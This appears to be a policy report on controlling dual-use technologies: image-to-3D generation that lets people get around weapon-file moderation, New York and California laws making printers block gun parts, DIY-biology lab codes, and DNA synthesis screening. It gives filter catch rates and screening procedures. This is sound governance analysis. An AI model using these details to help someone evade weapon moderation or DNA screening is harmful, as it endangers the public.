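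They first searched the three hosting sites by hand for 83 of these objects. They found an object of the same general kind for about 86 percent, but a precise match for only 42 percent. The list included objects such as keys, many of which are legal to share, so the 86 percent does not measure failed moderation. The 42 percent is more telling, because it means that for more than half the objects, a person who wanted that exact shape could not get it from these sites.

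The commercial image-to-3D services returned a shape for 99.72 percent of requests. Three requests, or 0.28 percent, triggered a moderation warning. The 99.72 percent includes every shape returned, whether or not it was accurate enough to be harmful, and some of the requests were for toy and science-fiction guns. The researchers had two other AI models rate, from 1 to 5, how well each shape preserved the dangerous features of the original. A score of 3 meant that the overall shape and proportions were right but fine details were blurred. On unaltered pictures, the commercial services averaged 3.19 and 3.36. Human raters agreed moderately with the AI models about which results were better.

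Deleting a file therefore no longer guarantees that a user will have to find another copy. A photograph shows the outer shape that makes a knuckleduster dangerous, but not the internal parts that a gun also needs. The researchers deliberately left out objects whose danger lies mainly in hidden mechanisms, and for legal and ethical reasons they did not test any printed gun part in a weapon. Someone who wants a working gun would still do better with the tested designs and instructions that the Gatalog gives away. Image-to-3D tools currently undermine hosts' rules on simple weapons, replicas and keys more than their rules on guns.

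The companies that run these tools could take over some of the checking that hosts do now. Liu and colleagues found that existing image filters, built mainly to catch other harmful content such as pornography, recognised at most 27 percent of the dangerous pictures. A filter trained for the purpose caught 87 percent, but it also flagged 7.4 percent of harmless lookalikes. Combining three kinds of safeguard let through less than 1 percent of harmful shapes but blocked about 11 percent of harmless requests, which a service with many hobbyist customers might find hard to accept.

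Those safeguards also work only if an operator keeps them on. The best open model, Trellis-2, preserved dangerous features about as well as the leading commercial service, with no statistically significant difference. Someone who runs such a model at home doesn't send requests to a company or upload files to a host, so neither can moderate what they make.

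## Laws that require 3D printers to block gun parts

Hosting sites can't control a gun file that someone has already saved. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that regulate the printers instead. If the rules take effect, sellers in both states could sell only 3D printers that check every job and refuse to make gun parts. Under both laws, the requirement may never begin if the technology doesn't work.

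### From people and files to machines

Earlier state laws dealt mainly with the people who made ghost guns and the files they used. In California, for example, only a licensed manufacturer may make a gun with a 3D printer, and nobody may sell a printer whose main function is making guns, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026). Police enforcing such laws have to find the offender, often after the gun has been made. A printer that blocked gun parts would intervene earlier, but it would also have to check the print jobs of everyone who isn't making a gun.

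The new approach is to control what the printer itself will make, much as a benchtop DNA synthesizer can be made to check a sequence before producing it. In 2025 the Manhattan District Attorney could only ask Creality to stop its printers from making gun parts, whereas a state law can bind every company that sells printers in the state.

New York also kept the older approach. The New York State Assembly's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026), the budget act that contains the printer rules, makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give gun-making code to anyone who lacks both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence. Senders have a defence if they reasonably believe the recipient won't misuse the code. A separate offence covers possessing the code with intent to make illegal guns or pass it to unlicensed New Yorkers. Mir (2026), in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, a post for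 the digital-rights group EFF, points out that this second offence does not clearly include the same defence. A journalist could therefore be allowed to send a file but not to possess it beforehand. Legislators had first proposed making both offences felonies.

### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the budget act on 27 May 2026. Its broad definition of a 3D printer, set out in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), covers any machine that makes an object from a digital design file by adding material or cutting it away. Factories use many of these cutting machines, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

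Each machine must have "blocking technology" that stops it from starting any job until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law does not specify how the algorithm should work or how accurate it must be. A working group convened by state agencies and the State University of New York has a year from its first meeting to recommend minimum standards. The state's criminal justice agency then has nine months to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers without this technology starts a year after that. If each step takes the full time allowed, the ban would begin in late May 2029.

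The working group can also report that blocking is not technologically feasible. The agency then issues no rules until the group finds that it is feasible, and the law sets no end date for this process.

The penalties are weaker than they first appear, because the civil penalty seems not to cover shops that sell only ordinary printers. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales and order sellers to return money, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. "Gun industry members" also face a civil penalty of $5,000 per product, but the budget act defines them as businesses dealing in guns, ammunition, gun parts or gun-making code, and the penalty applies only to those same goods.

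### California's law and the wait for ASTM

California's bill was much stricter in June 2026 than when it passed. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) would have required the state's Department of Justice to publish standards by September 2028 and banned the sale of non-compliant printers from December 2029. Sellers would have faced penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and disabling the blocking technology to make guns would have been a crime.

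In August legislators removed the fixed dates, the $25,000 penalty and the new crime. The Assembly approved the amended bill 60 to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), and it became law on 26 September. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), makes all the requirements depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for industry.

By July 2027 the Department of Justice must begin checking every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If the standard shows that equipping printers with the technology is feasible, the department then has 24 months to issue its own rules, which may differ from ASTM's, and the sales ban starts a year later. If ASTM has not published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking.

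| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers |
| Jobs the machine must refuse | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, other major components, machine-gun conversion parts | Guns, as the state's Penal Code defines them, and machine-gun conversion parts |
| Who writes the rules | Criminal justice agency, advised by a working group | Department of Justice, after ASTM publishes a standard |
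| Latest start if everyone meets the deadlines | May 2029, unless the working group finds blocking infeasible | Mid-2032, or possibly never if ASTM misses the July 2029 date |
| Penalties | Court orders, repayment and damages, plus $5,000 per product for gun businesses | None in the law itself |
| Exemptions | Buyers with both gun licences, once the attorney general approves | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and any others the department adds |

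The August changes weakened parts of the bill but also removed the June version's exemption for printers made solely for aerospace, medical, car and engineering companies. The full title of *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, an article on the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, adds that the bill "Expands to Industrial Machines".

*California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that existing machines will be exempt. That is true for owners who keep them, since neither state bans owning or using an older printer. Selling one is riskier because both bans cover sales by anyone and neither law has an exception for second-hand machines, although the June version of California's did.

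Legislators in Washington State proposed a blocking rule before New York did, and Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* mentions a similar bill in Colorado, but New York was the first state to enact a mandate. Because of First Amendment concerns, Colorado legislators dropped a proposal to criminalise gun files.

### How a printer could recognise a gun part

Printing an object takes several steps, and a check for gun parts could happen at any of them. A designer draws the object and saves its surface as a design file. A program called a slicer then divides the shape into thin layers and writes instructions (G-code) for where the printer should move and when it should release material. The printer's built-in software, or firmware, carries out those instructions.

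The simplest check compares the file with a library of known gun designs. New York's law lets the state build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software developers under safeguards. An exact match is quick to find and almost never wrong, but the check can identify only designs already in the library. California's June version would have required detectors to recognise modified copies too.

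A more ambitious approach is to analyze an object's shape. One method compares its dimensions and structural features with those of gun parts. Another uses a machine-learning model trained on examples of guns and harmless objects to classify new files. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies flowers from photographs (ABC News). Shape checks can catch designs that nobody has catalogued, but they are also more likely to block harmless parts that resemble gun parts.

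Where the check takes place matters almost as much as the method. Firmware can check every job that reaches the printer, but it has to reconstruct the object from a long list of movements, often on a small processor. A slicer has the complete shape and runs on a more powerful computer, but relying on it requires the manufacturer to make the printer reject jobs from any other program. A remote server could run larger models and always use the latest library, but users would have to send it their designs. Neither state has chosen among these options.

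### What the tests show

In *C3PO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to test detection. They sorted 22 digital models into ten classes, including pistols, revolvers, gun parts, toy guns, cups and horses. They rotated each model to many angles, because people can print the same object in any position.

Li and colleagues tested two ways for a printer to identify an object. In the first, a recognition program reads the complete G-code before printing begins and converts it into flat images of the object from three directions. They made 62,200 of these images. In the second, the program cannot read the G-code and instead uses camera views of the object as it is printed layer by layer, becoming more confident as more of it appears. For this method they made 671,677 images, which they simulated from G-code rather than photographed. They reported that deep-learning models could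 recognise weapons in both settings, and called the results promising.

The dataset has only 22 models, far too few to show that a legal mandate would work. More than 1,000 gun designs are now online, and people print many more kinds of harmless objects than cups, horses and trophies. A program can learn what the 22 models look like without learning what makes something a gun part.

The image filter that Liu and colleagues trained for image-to-3D services is more recent, but its task was different. A printer would check shapes instead of pictures, and most of its print jobs would look nothing like a weapon.

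No public test has shown that a detector can identify gun parts accurately enough for use on ordinary printers. A convincing test would use gun designs new to the detector and a large sample of real print jobs, and would report both missed gun parts and false alarms. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-search software, told ABC News that the technology "is ready to be applied to this problem". Even if it finds similar shapes well, it could still stop many innocent print jobs.

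### False alarms in a million print jobs

Even a detector that sounds very accurate can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if gun parts are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that people send a million jobs to their printers and 100 of them are gun parts. A detector that catches 99 percent of the gun parts and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would flag 99 gun parts and 9,999 other jobs.

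It would stop 99 gun parts and miss one. It would also stop 1 percent of the 999,900 other jobs, which is 9,999. Of the 10,098 jobs stopped, 99 would be gun parts, or just under 1 percent.

Catching the last gun part would barely change that figure, but reducing false alarms would improve it much more, as the table shows for the same million jobs.

| Innocent jobs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
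|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 99 | 91% |

The result also depends on how common gun parts are, which nobody knows. If 1,000 of the million jobs were gun parts instead of 100, about 9 percent of the jobs the first detector flagged would be gun parts.

Neither law requires printers to report refused jobs to the police, so most false alarms would waste a user's time rather than start an investigation. Someone who prints 200 harmless objects a year would have two of them refused on average. But someone who makes brackets, tubes or toy guns might have a job refused every week, while someone who prints vases might never have one refused.

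### The case for blocking

Supporters' better argument is that blocking would make printing a gun harder for people with little skill, even if it didn't stop every determined gun maker. The Gatalog tests and documents its designs so that a stranger can build a working gun, and some consumer printers now cost only a few hundred dollars. Everytown's *Leading the Way* cites a San Jose case in which police found two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom. A printer that blocked common designs might stop some young or impulsive users who would not look for another way.

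EFF replies that anyone determined to print a gun will still manage it, and that legislators have stopped even requiring the technology to work. An earlier version of California's bill would have required protection against "a technically skilled user", while a later one required only measures that made foreseeable attempts at evasion less likely to succeed. This weakens any claim that the law would end gun printing. Deterring unskilled users could still be worthwhile, but nobody has measured how many of them would give up. Older printers will also stay in use for years, and one industry estimate puts the number of 3D printers worldwide at more than 3 million already.

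The other argument for blocking is that two large states can set a standard for the whole industry. Opponents such as EFF agree, warning that manufacturers rarely build a version of a product for New York alone, so a rule there would in practice become a national one. Supporters see this as an advantage because buyers could not easily avoid the rule by ordering from a neighbouring state. But a badly written standard would also affect people whose own legislators never voted for it.

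The printer industry has no united position on these laws. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told ABC News that his group supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work".

### Objections from EFF and printer users

Groups that seldom work together opposed California's bill, including the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, the California Rifle and Pistol Association, the American Civil Liberties Union in California, the Free Software Foundation, the repair company iFixit, several community workshops and some aerospace manufacturers. Many had no interest in printed guns and objected to how the bill would affect people who use 3D printers for other purposes.

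Privacy is one of EFF's main concerns. A detector has to examine every print job, and if it does so on a company's server, a data breach could expose unreleased products or personal designs. A check that runs entirely inside the printer would avoid most of this risk. Neither law requires or forbids using a server, and neither limits how long a company may keep the files. The people writing the standards could add restrictions on both.

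Open firmware is harder to accommodate. Many hobbyists use printers whose software they can read, change and replace, and they often choose their own slicer. A printer that accepts jobs only from its maker's program would shut them out and could let the company lock in its customers. California's June version tried to allow open-source designs if they were just as hard to defeat. The final law no longer makes it a crime to disable the blocking, so an owner who replaces the firmware does not break this law. But it still defines blocking technology as "capable of ensuring" that an unchecked job won't print, and manufacturers may struggle to meet that definition if owners can replace the software.

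Users who make ordinary parts fear that a detector will mistake their work for gun components. The shape of a tube or bracket often isn't enough to show what it is for. The standard could strictly limit false alarms, and manufacturers could offer a quick way to appeal. But a detector that raised fewer alarms would also tend to miss more gun parts, and an appeal would require a human reviewer to see the design, which brings back the privacy problem.

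EFF also distrusts the process. Mir notes that New York's working group has no duty to work in public or protect consumers, and fears that established manufacturers could shape the standard to keep out competitors. The group must include a range of expertise, though, including digital security and consumer product safety. California's department must consult stakeholders when it writes its rules, but ASTM may already have done much of the technical work by then.

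Some printer users object in principle to a tool that screens what its owner makes. One, quoted in Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful*, pointed out that nobody requires table saws "to scan wood for weapon shapes". Supporters of these laws can answer that some office machines already block certain jobs.

### Why banknotes are easier to recognise

Many colour photocopiers will not copy banknotes, and some image-editing programs will not open pictures of them. Central banks helped develop the technology, and manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. The checks have drawn far less opposition than those proposed for 3D printers, partly because few people encounter them.

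EFF disputes the comparison, saying that a gun is not "a highly specific design like paper currency". Genuine notes of a given kind are flat and share the same design, size and colours. A central bank also controls the design, so it can add features that machines will recognise, such as the pattern of small rings on many notes. A copier only has to find that pattern, which hardly ever appears on anything else, and does not have to work out what the page is for.

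Gun parts have no such marker, and their designers have no reason to add one. An object is a gun part because of how it works with other parts, and many different shapes can do the same job. Some of those shapes also have innocent uses, whereas very few people need a full-size colour copy of a banknote.

Matching files against a library comes closest to the banknote system, and it would raise few false alarms. But a central bank may keep the same note in circulation for a decade or more, while gun designers can publish a new part whenever they like.

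## Community biology labs and their codes of conduct

A community lab controls its room and equipment, so it can enforce rules in ways that people who share gun files online cannot. It can turn a person away or refuse an experiment. DIY biologists also started writing rules before anyone in the movement had caused serious harm.

### How community labs arose

Amateur genetic engineering began to attract attention in the early 2000s. Mac Cowell and Jason Bobe started DIYbio.org in 2008 or 2009 (accounts differ) as a meeting place for people doing biology outside institutions. Shared labs soon followed, including Genspace in New York and BioCurious in Silicon Valley, which raised $35,000 on Kickstarter. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) traces this history and the rules that developed alongside it. According to *DIY biology a risk in the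 making*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, DIYbio.org's database now lists 64 community labs and more than 30 active groups, and the real number is probably higher.

Members of community labs identify species from their DNA, modify yeast and harmless bacteria, build cheap equipment, make art and teach classes. The Open Insulin Project, which began at a community lab in Oakland in 2015, aims to sell insulin for $7 a vial, compared with $175 to $300 for commercial insulin. Some people work at home with kits. A *New Yorker* writer who had done no lab work since high school used a $209 kit to make bacteria resistant to an antibiotic over a weekend. Mehlman and colleagues point out that bacteria with the same resistance are already common in American meat, so her experiment added little risk.

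The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published an early survey of DIY biologists in 2013. Only 8 percent of the 359 respondents worked exclusively at home, contrary to the popular image of the garage geneticist, though people who hide their work were unlikely to respond.

Erikainen (2022), in *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, studied how DIYbio groups describe themselves. In late 2019 she collected the aims, values, and ethics and safety statements on the websites of 88 initiatives, 31 of them in the United States and only eight in low- and middle-income countries. She found that the groups want to change who does science and how it is governed, and that some openly challenge the ethical norms of universities. As Erikainen acknowledges, founders or organisers often write these websites. Her study therefore shows what the groups profess, but not what their members do in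 the lab.

### The FBI and the 2011 codes

The FBI put amateur biologists under surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, before they had a code of conduct. Agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion that they held dangerous chemicals. The bureau then tried to cooperate with amateur biologists. From 2009 it sent observers to their meetings and labs, and in 2012 it paid for DIY biologists to attend a joint meeting on biosafety. It also sponsored iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. Some labs began telling agents about their events and experiments.

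Safety was one of DIYbio.org's founding aims. Bobe said that amateurs needed somewhere to think through problems too big for any one of them, including safety and regulation. The organisation's statement of purpose, reproduced on the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *DIYbio.org* page, called for a code of ethics and "responsible oversight".

DIYbio.org organised two congresses in 2011 to write the code. Delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and members of six North American groups met in San Francisco in July. DIYbio.org's account, *Codes*, describes the goal as an "aspirational" code. The two meetings produced different texts, which *Code of Ethics* sets out together.

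| | North American code | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | 7 | 10 |
| Safety | "Adopt safe practices" | "Adopt safe practices" |
| Peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "should only" be used for them | Biotechnology "must only" be used for them |
| Transparency | Share ideas, knowledge and data | Share ideas, knowledge, data and results |
| Principles found only in this code | Respect for the environment, tinkering | Modesty, listening to the community's concerns, respect for living systems, responsibility, accountability |

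The European code is a little firmer because it includes a commitment to remain accountable for upholding it, while the North American code ends with praise for tinkering as a source of innovation. Neither defines a safe practice, names a forbidden organism or specifies consequences for breaking the code. Both call for openness and safety, but neither covers what to do when publishing a result would be dangerous. Nobody has formally revised either text since 2011.

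It was also unclear whom the codes covered. In *Report on Governing Amateur Biology and Codes of Ethics*, Bobe (2013) welcomed a research report's recognition of the codes, but Bryan Bishop, another member of the mailing list, objected that delegates could not represent "unaffiliated individuals". He had a point, since people who would ignore a code are especially unlikely to send a delegate.

The codes came before any serious misuse, which counts in the community's favour. But they came after the raids, while the FBI was attending meetings, so fear of regulation may have contributed as much as the members' own values. Outsiders also paid for much of the later safety work. The Wilson Center and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded Ask a Biosafety Expert (called "Ask a Biosafety Officer" in some accounts), a free advice service that DIYbio.org opened in January 2013. Anyone could send in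 a question, and a panel of volunteer biosafety professionals would discuss it and publish an answer. The service closed because of the cost of liability insurance, according to Mehlman and colleagues, and DIYbio.org largely stopped operating in 2018.

### BioCurious's safety procedure

Individual labs wrote the detailed rules that the codes lacked. Most labs limit members to Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four, which covers well-understood organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill. BioCurious compares its lab to one in a high school.

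By 2014 BioCurious required everyone who worked at the bench to attend a safety orientation, whatever their education or experience. Members who wanted to use an organism not on its approved list had to ask the safety committee, which could approve, change or reject the experiment. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) cite these rules in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* as evidence that the community took safety seriously.

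BioCurious now reviews every project, not just those with unlisted organisms. According to its *FAQ's*, a new member must pass a safety test and get the committee's approval for a project before starting work. For example, the lab allows copying genes in standard laboratory strains of bacteria but not work with blood products. Nobody may bring in an organism or sample from outside without approval. The lab's code of conduct also bans taking samples from people or injecting anything into them.

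Other labs have copied and adapted these rules. Baltimore Under Ground Science Space (BUGSS) based its first manual, in 2012, on BioCurious's. MakeHaven, a community workshop in Connecticut, has an access rule that closely matches BUGSS's: people may work in the biology lab only after safety training or in a supervised class, and other guests may only watch. The current *BUGSS Safety Manual* (Wonilowicz, 2025) differs from BioCurious's rules on reviewing experiments. It states that the lab does not want to review every experiment and expects members to apply general rules responsibly. Members must ask before doing anything the manual does not expressly permit, and need written approval to bring in an organism that is not already in the inventory. They may not try to create organisms that cause disease in people, or work with DNA from the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls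 most tightly.

BioCurious's system catches a bad idea even if the person proposing it doesn't recognise the danger, but it needs volunteers with the time and expertise to read every proposal. The BUGSS system takes less work to run but relies more on members knowing when to ask. Both labs can enforce their rules by withholding access, but their written procedures don't show how often they have refused a project.

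### The biosafety board for COVID-19 projects

The best evidence of how the rules work in practice comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020 hundreds of DIY biologists gathered on Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform for open science, to work on tests, treatments and protective equipment. For *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (2023), Wexler, Choi and colleagues searched six months of JOGL's public chat channels for discussions of biosafety and analysed about 1,300 pages of material. In 2021 they interviewed 31 people: 13 involved in biosafety, 12 working on projects and six of JOGL's leaders.

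Members raised safety concerns quickly. One interviewee recalled that early on, people talked about swabbing surfaces for the virus, which would have brought it into their labs, and others soon told them to stop and think. On 11 March JOGL's chief executive, Thomas Landrain, proposed a biosafety board. By early April its ten members had published 15 pages of guidelines, which told people, among other things, not to test anything on humans or animals without approval. They moved fast partly because many already knew one another and had access to an unfinished safety handbook for community labs that had taken years of work.

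The board's members then argued over whether it should have the power to approve or ban projects. Most preferred only to give advice. Some doubted that the community would accept their authority, and there was no procedure for appeals or penalties. Others worried that they could be liable if a project they approved hurt someone, the same problem that had closed the advice service. JOGL's leaders kept the power to exclude people, but the platform's code of conduct covered harassment and trolling, not unsafe experiments.

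Later in 2020, a group called RaDVaC, which had published instructions for a homemade COVID-19 vaccine that people could give themselves, wanted to join JOGL. After an informal call with JOGL's leaders and two board members, RaDVaC went no further on the platform. Nobody had formally reviewed the request, and interviewees disagreed about whether JOGL had rejected it and whether the guidelines had played any part. Two thought written limits made it easier to say no. RaDVaC's instructions were still on its own website, so JOGL had withheld its endorsement and its audience without stopping the vaccine.

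The guidelines had less visible effect on ordinary projects. JOGL offered small grants, and applicants had to tick a box saying that they had read the guidelines and would follow them. All eight interviewed project members with a grant knew about the guidelines, but only one of the four without a grant did. None of the 12 mentioned using them. Many projects involved no biological samples or never got far enough to need safety advice, and several interviewees believed that the people running advanced projects already knew how to work safely. The sample is too small to measure how much the guidelines changed behaviour across JOGL, but it does suggest that a lab or platform can make people aware of its rules by attaching them to something people want, such as money.

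### How labs differ between countries

Community labs differ in how much they depend on their own rules. Eireiner found that Canada's public health agency relied heavily on self-regulation. It brought DIY biologists together at summits in 2016 and 2020 and gave them guidance without adding regulations. Her eight Canadian interviewees generally approved of this approach. Some argued that newcomers can't get far without help from other members, who would notice anything dangerous.

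German law, by contrast, bans genetic engineering outside licensed laboratories. British labs need formal approval to work with genetically modified organisms, and in 2022 only two community labs, in London and Cambridge, had it. The law may explain a clean record in these countries as much as any code of conduct does.

Eireiner's British interviewees also described "zombie spaces", groups that seem active online but don't answer messages. Some regulators told her they had written to DIY groups and heard nothing back. A lab without enough volunteers to answer its email may also struggle to review experiments. Eireiner recruited through community events and referrals, so her study probably underrepresents people who work alone at home, where lab rules don't apply.

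### Self-experiments by Zayner and Traywick

Josiah Zayner owned The Odin, a company that sells genetic engineering kits to amateurs. In October 2017 he injected himself, live on the internet, with DNA meant to edit a gene that limits muscle growth, but it had no such effect. Four months later Aaron Traywick, who ran a small company called Ascendance Biomedical, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment in front of an audience in Austin, Texas. (Eireiner attributes the second injection to Zayner.) Traywick died in April 2018 in an apparently unrelated accident.

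A community lab could have refused to host either experiment, but neither man needed one, because each had a company and a way to reach an audience. Other DIY biologists could criticise them, decline to work with them and tell reporters that they did not represent the movement. Eireiner's Canadian interviewees were still distancing themselves years later, and one said that regulators trusted his community because "they recognise we're not Josiah Zayner". Mehlman and colleagues list disapproval on social media as the community's current response to worrying experiments. Such disapproval may damage a person's reputation among DIY biologists, but someone seeking publicity may gain more from the attention than he loses.

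The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in November 2017 by stating that it is illegal to sell gene therapies for self-administration, or kits for making them, without its authorisation. The statement was aimed at sellers and did not deter Traywick. The FDA has little power over someone who makes a treatment at home from materials that never crossed a state line, and inspectors might need a warrant to enter the house. By 2023 the agency had taken no enforcement action against any individual DIY biologist, according to Mehlman and colleagues.

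In 2019, California legislators responded to Zayner's stunt by unanimously passing a law that bans the sale of gene-therapy kits unless the package warns that the kit is not for self-administration. The law was mostly symbolic as a control on self-experiments, because it requires a warning label but doesn't prohibit self-injection. *MIT Technology Review* reported that no product then on sale met the law's definition of a kit.

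Mehlman and colleagues propose that the community set up a voluntary board to review experiments and adopt an ethical duty to report dangerous ones. The board could offer liability insurance to people who submit their projects, as amateur rocketry associations already do for their members. This would give people who work alone a reason to accept review, which disapproval does not. However, someone would have to pay for the insurance, which the earlier advice service could not afford.

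Illegal commercial labs are a separate problem. In December 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, discovered an unlicensed laboratory in a warehouse, where a company kept hundreds of mice and many containers of biological material, some labeled with the names of pathogens. Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran it with selling misbranded medical tests and lying to investigators. The case exposed a gap in the oversight of private laboratories. But the lab was a concealed business with no open membership, so the case provides little evidence about whether community labs enforce their codes.

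### Did the codes work, or was biology too hard?

Mehlman and colleagues knew of no dangerous lapses at community labs and considered the existing mix of self-governance and law adequate for the time being. The codes and lab rules may explain this record, but DIY biologists may also have lacked the skill and equipment to do much harm.

The second explanation depends largely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Jefferson and colleagues distinguish three kinds: knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been, physical skill such as a feel for handling tiny volumes of liquid, and knowledge held by teams whose members combine different expertise. Members of a Manchester group said they needed weeks to learn to use a micropipette properly, which is a basic skill in any biology lab. Even professionals struggle with published methods.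 When scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, one of the hardest steps depended on craft skills that the published protocol did not convey.

This explains the record of novices better than that of the whole movement, since many members are trained biologists who learned these skills at university or at work. They probably learned safe habits there too, as JOGL's interviewees suggested. For them, community labs' limited equipment may matter more than any lack of skill. Some of Eireiner's interviewees made this argument, saying that universities' better facilities give more scope for accidents and deliberate misuse.

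The absence of serious incidents can't settle whether the codes of conduct work, because it is likely either way. Suppose the chance of a decade without a serious incident is 95 percent if the codes work and 90 percent if they do nothing. After such a decade, someone who initially gave the codes a 50 percent chance of working should raise that estimate to only about 51 percent.

Cases in which the rules clearly succeeded or failed are more informative. Zayner and Traywick ignored the movement's norms, and neither injection appears to have caused serious harm, which suggests that technical limits kept the harm low. But both men were experimenting on themselves, and their failures don't show what a skilled person with a dangerous organism could do. In the JOGL discussion about collecting virus samples, the restraint seems to have come from norms rather than technical limits. The people involved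 could easily have swabbed a contaminated surface, but by the interviewee's account, other members made them reconsider.

The codes therefore probably helped to prevent accidents among people who wanted to belong to the community. There is much less evidence that anyone in these labs meant harm, or that the codes stopped anyone who did. The difficulty of the work and the checks that some DNA suppliers make on their customers more plausibly explain the apparent lack of deliberate misuse so far.

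### AI and lab rules in 2025 and 2026

If biology becomes easier, preventing misuse will depend more on the codes. In October 2026 scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, challenged the idea that inexperience reliably prevents misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic lab skills. A trial published in 2026 found that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant advantage on a core set of laboratory tasks. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given wrong advice, a problem that newer models have partly overcome.

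Automation could also remove some of the manual difficulty. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the instruments. Requesters need less practical skill, although people still had to build the lab, prepare its materials and fix some of its equipment. Turner notes that the experiments involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals, and did not test whether a novice could do anything dangerous.

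Community labs show little sign of having changed their rules in response. BUGSS rewrote its manual in May 2025 to reflect current practices, but its rules on organisms and genetic engineering do not mention AI, and neither do BioCurious's current biosafety rules. Two labs are too few to show what the rest have done. These two may also have had no pressing need for a new rule, because their restrictions apply to the organism and the procedure, whether the idea came from a textbook or an AI model. Those restrictions do not cover a person who follows a model's advice at home, just as they did not cover Zayner.

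## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Labs usually order DNA with a particular sequence from a company, whatever their own rules are. The company can check the order and the customer before shipping, which makes DNA synthesis one of the clearest chokepoints in biology. Suppliers began screening voluntarily about 25 years ago. In November 2026 the US government made screening a condition of federal research funding, but people who take no federal money can still buy from companies that don't screen.

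### How suppliers began

Blue Heron Biotech, an American company founded in 1999, was one of the first to check its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to try a program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how other companies followed.

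The industry soon had reasons to worry about its legal position and reputation. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared an ordinary order could implicate them. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian*, using an invented company name, ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. Scientists had helped him choose a fragment that posed as little hazard as possible. His story revealed that many suppliers did not check every order. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on precautions and to lobby for regulation they considered sensible. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

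Price competition then nearly produced a weaker standard. In 2009 an association founded by five German suppliers was finishing a code of conduct under which experts would examine suspicious orders. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed dropping the experts and relying on an automated comparison with a list of dangerous sequences. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and the companies withdrew the proposal by September after criticism. In November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol included human review.

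The suppliers wrote these rules without waiting for an attack, which counts as self-governance. They also wanted to influence any law Congress might pass, and they knew a disaster involving mail-order DNA would hurt every company in the business.

### What happens to an order

The consortium's protocol and the US government's guidance describe much the same procedure. The supplier first identifies the customer. It collects a shipping address, an institution's name and contact details, and checks the customer's name against official lists of people it may not sell to.

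Software then compares the ordered sequence with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with a large public collection such as GenBank, run by the US National Institutes of Health. It also works out which proteins the DNA could encode and compares those, since different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. A resemblance to a pathogen doesn't prove that an order is dangerous, because harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. Under US guidance from 2010, suppliers looked for the "best match" and investigated an order if that match came from a regulated pathogen or toxin and no harmless organism matched equally well.

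A human expert reviews each flagged order and can accept it, reject it or ask for more information about the customer. In the last case, the supplier asks the customer what the DNA is for and checks that the use is legitimate. The consortium also advises its members to consider whether the customer seems knowledgeable and gives consistent answers.

These checks are hardest on people without an institutional affiliation. The 2010 guidance let suppliers vet these customers through references, but since 2017 the consortium's members have promised to sell DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories. Most community labs should rarely encounter this restriction, because their own safety rules already exclude dangerous organisms.

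If the supplier still has doubts, it can refuse the order and contact the FBI, which has weapons of mass destruction coordinators in its field offices. Companies find this step difficult because customers expect them to protect confidential designs. Finally, the supplier records the order and the screening result. Consortium members keep these records for at least eight years. The US government originally recommended that period because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges for possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose.

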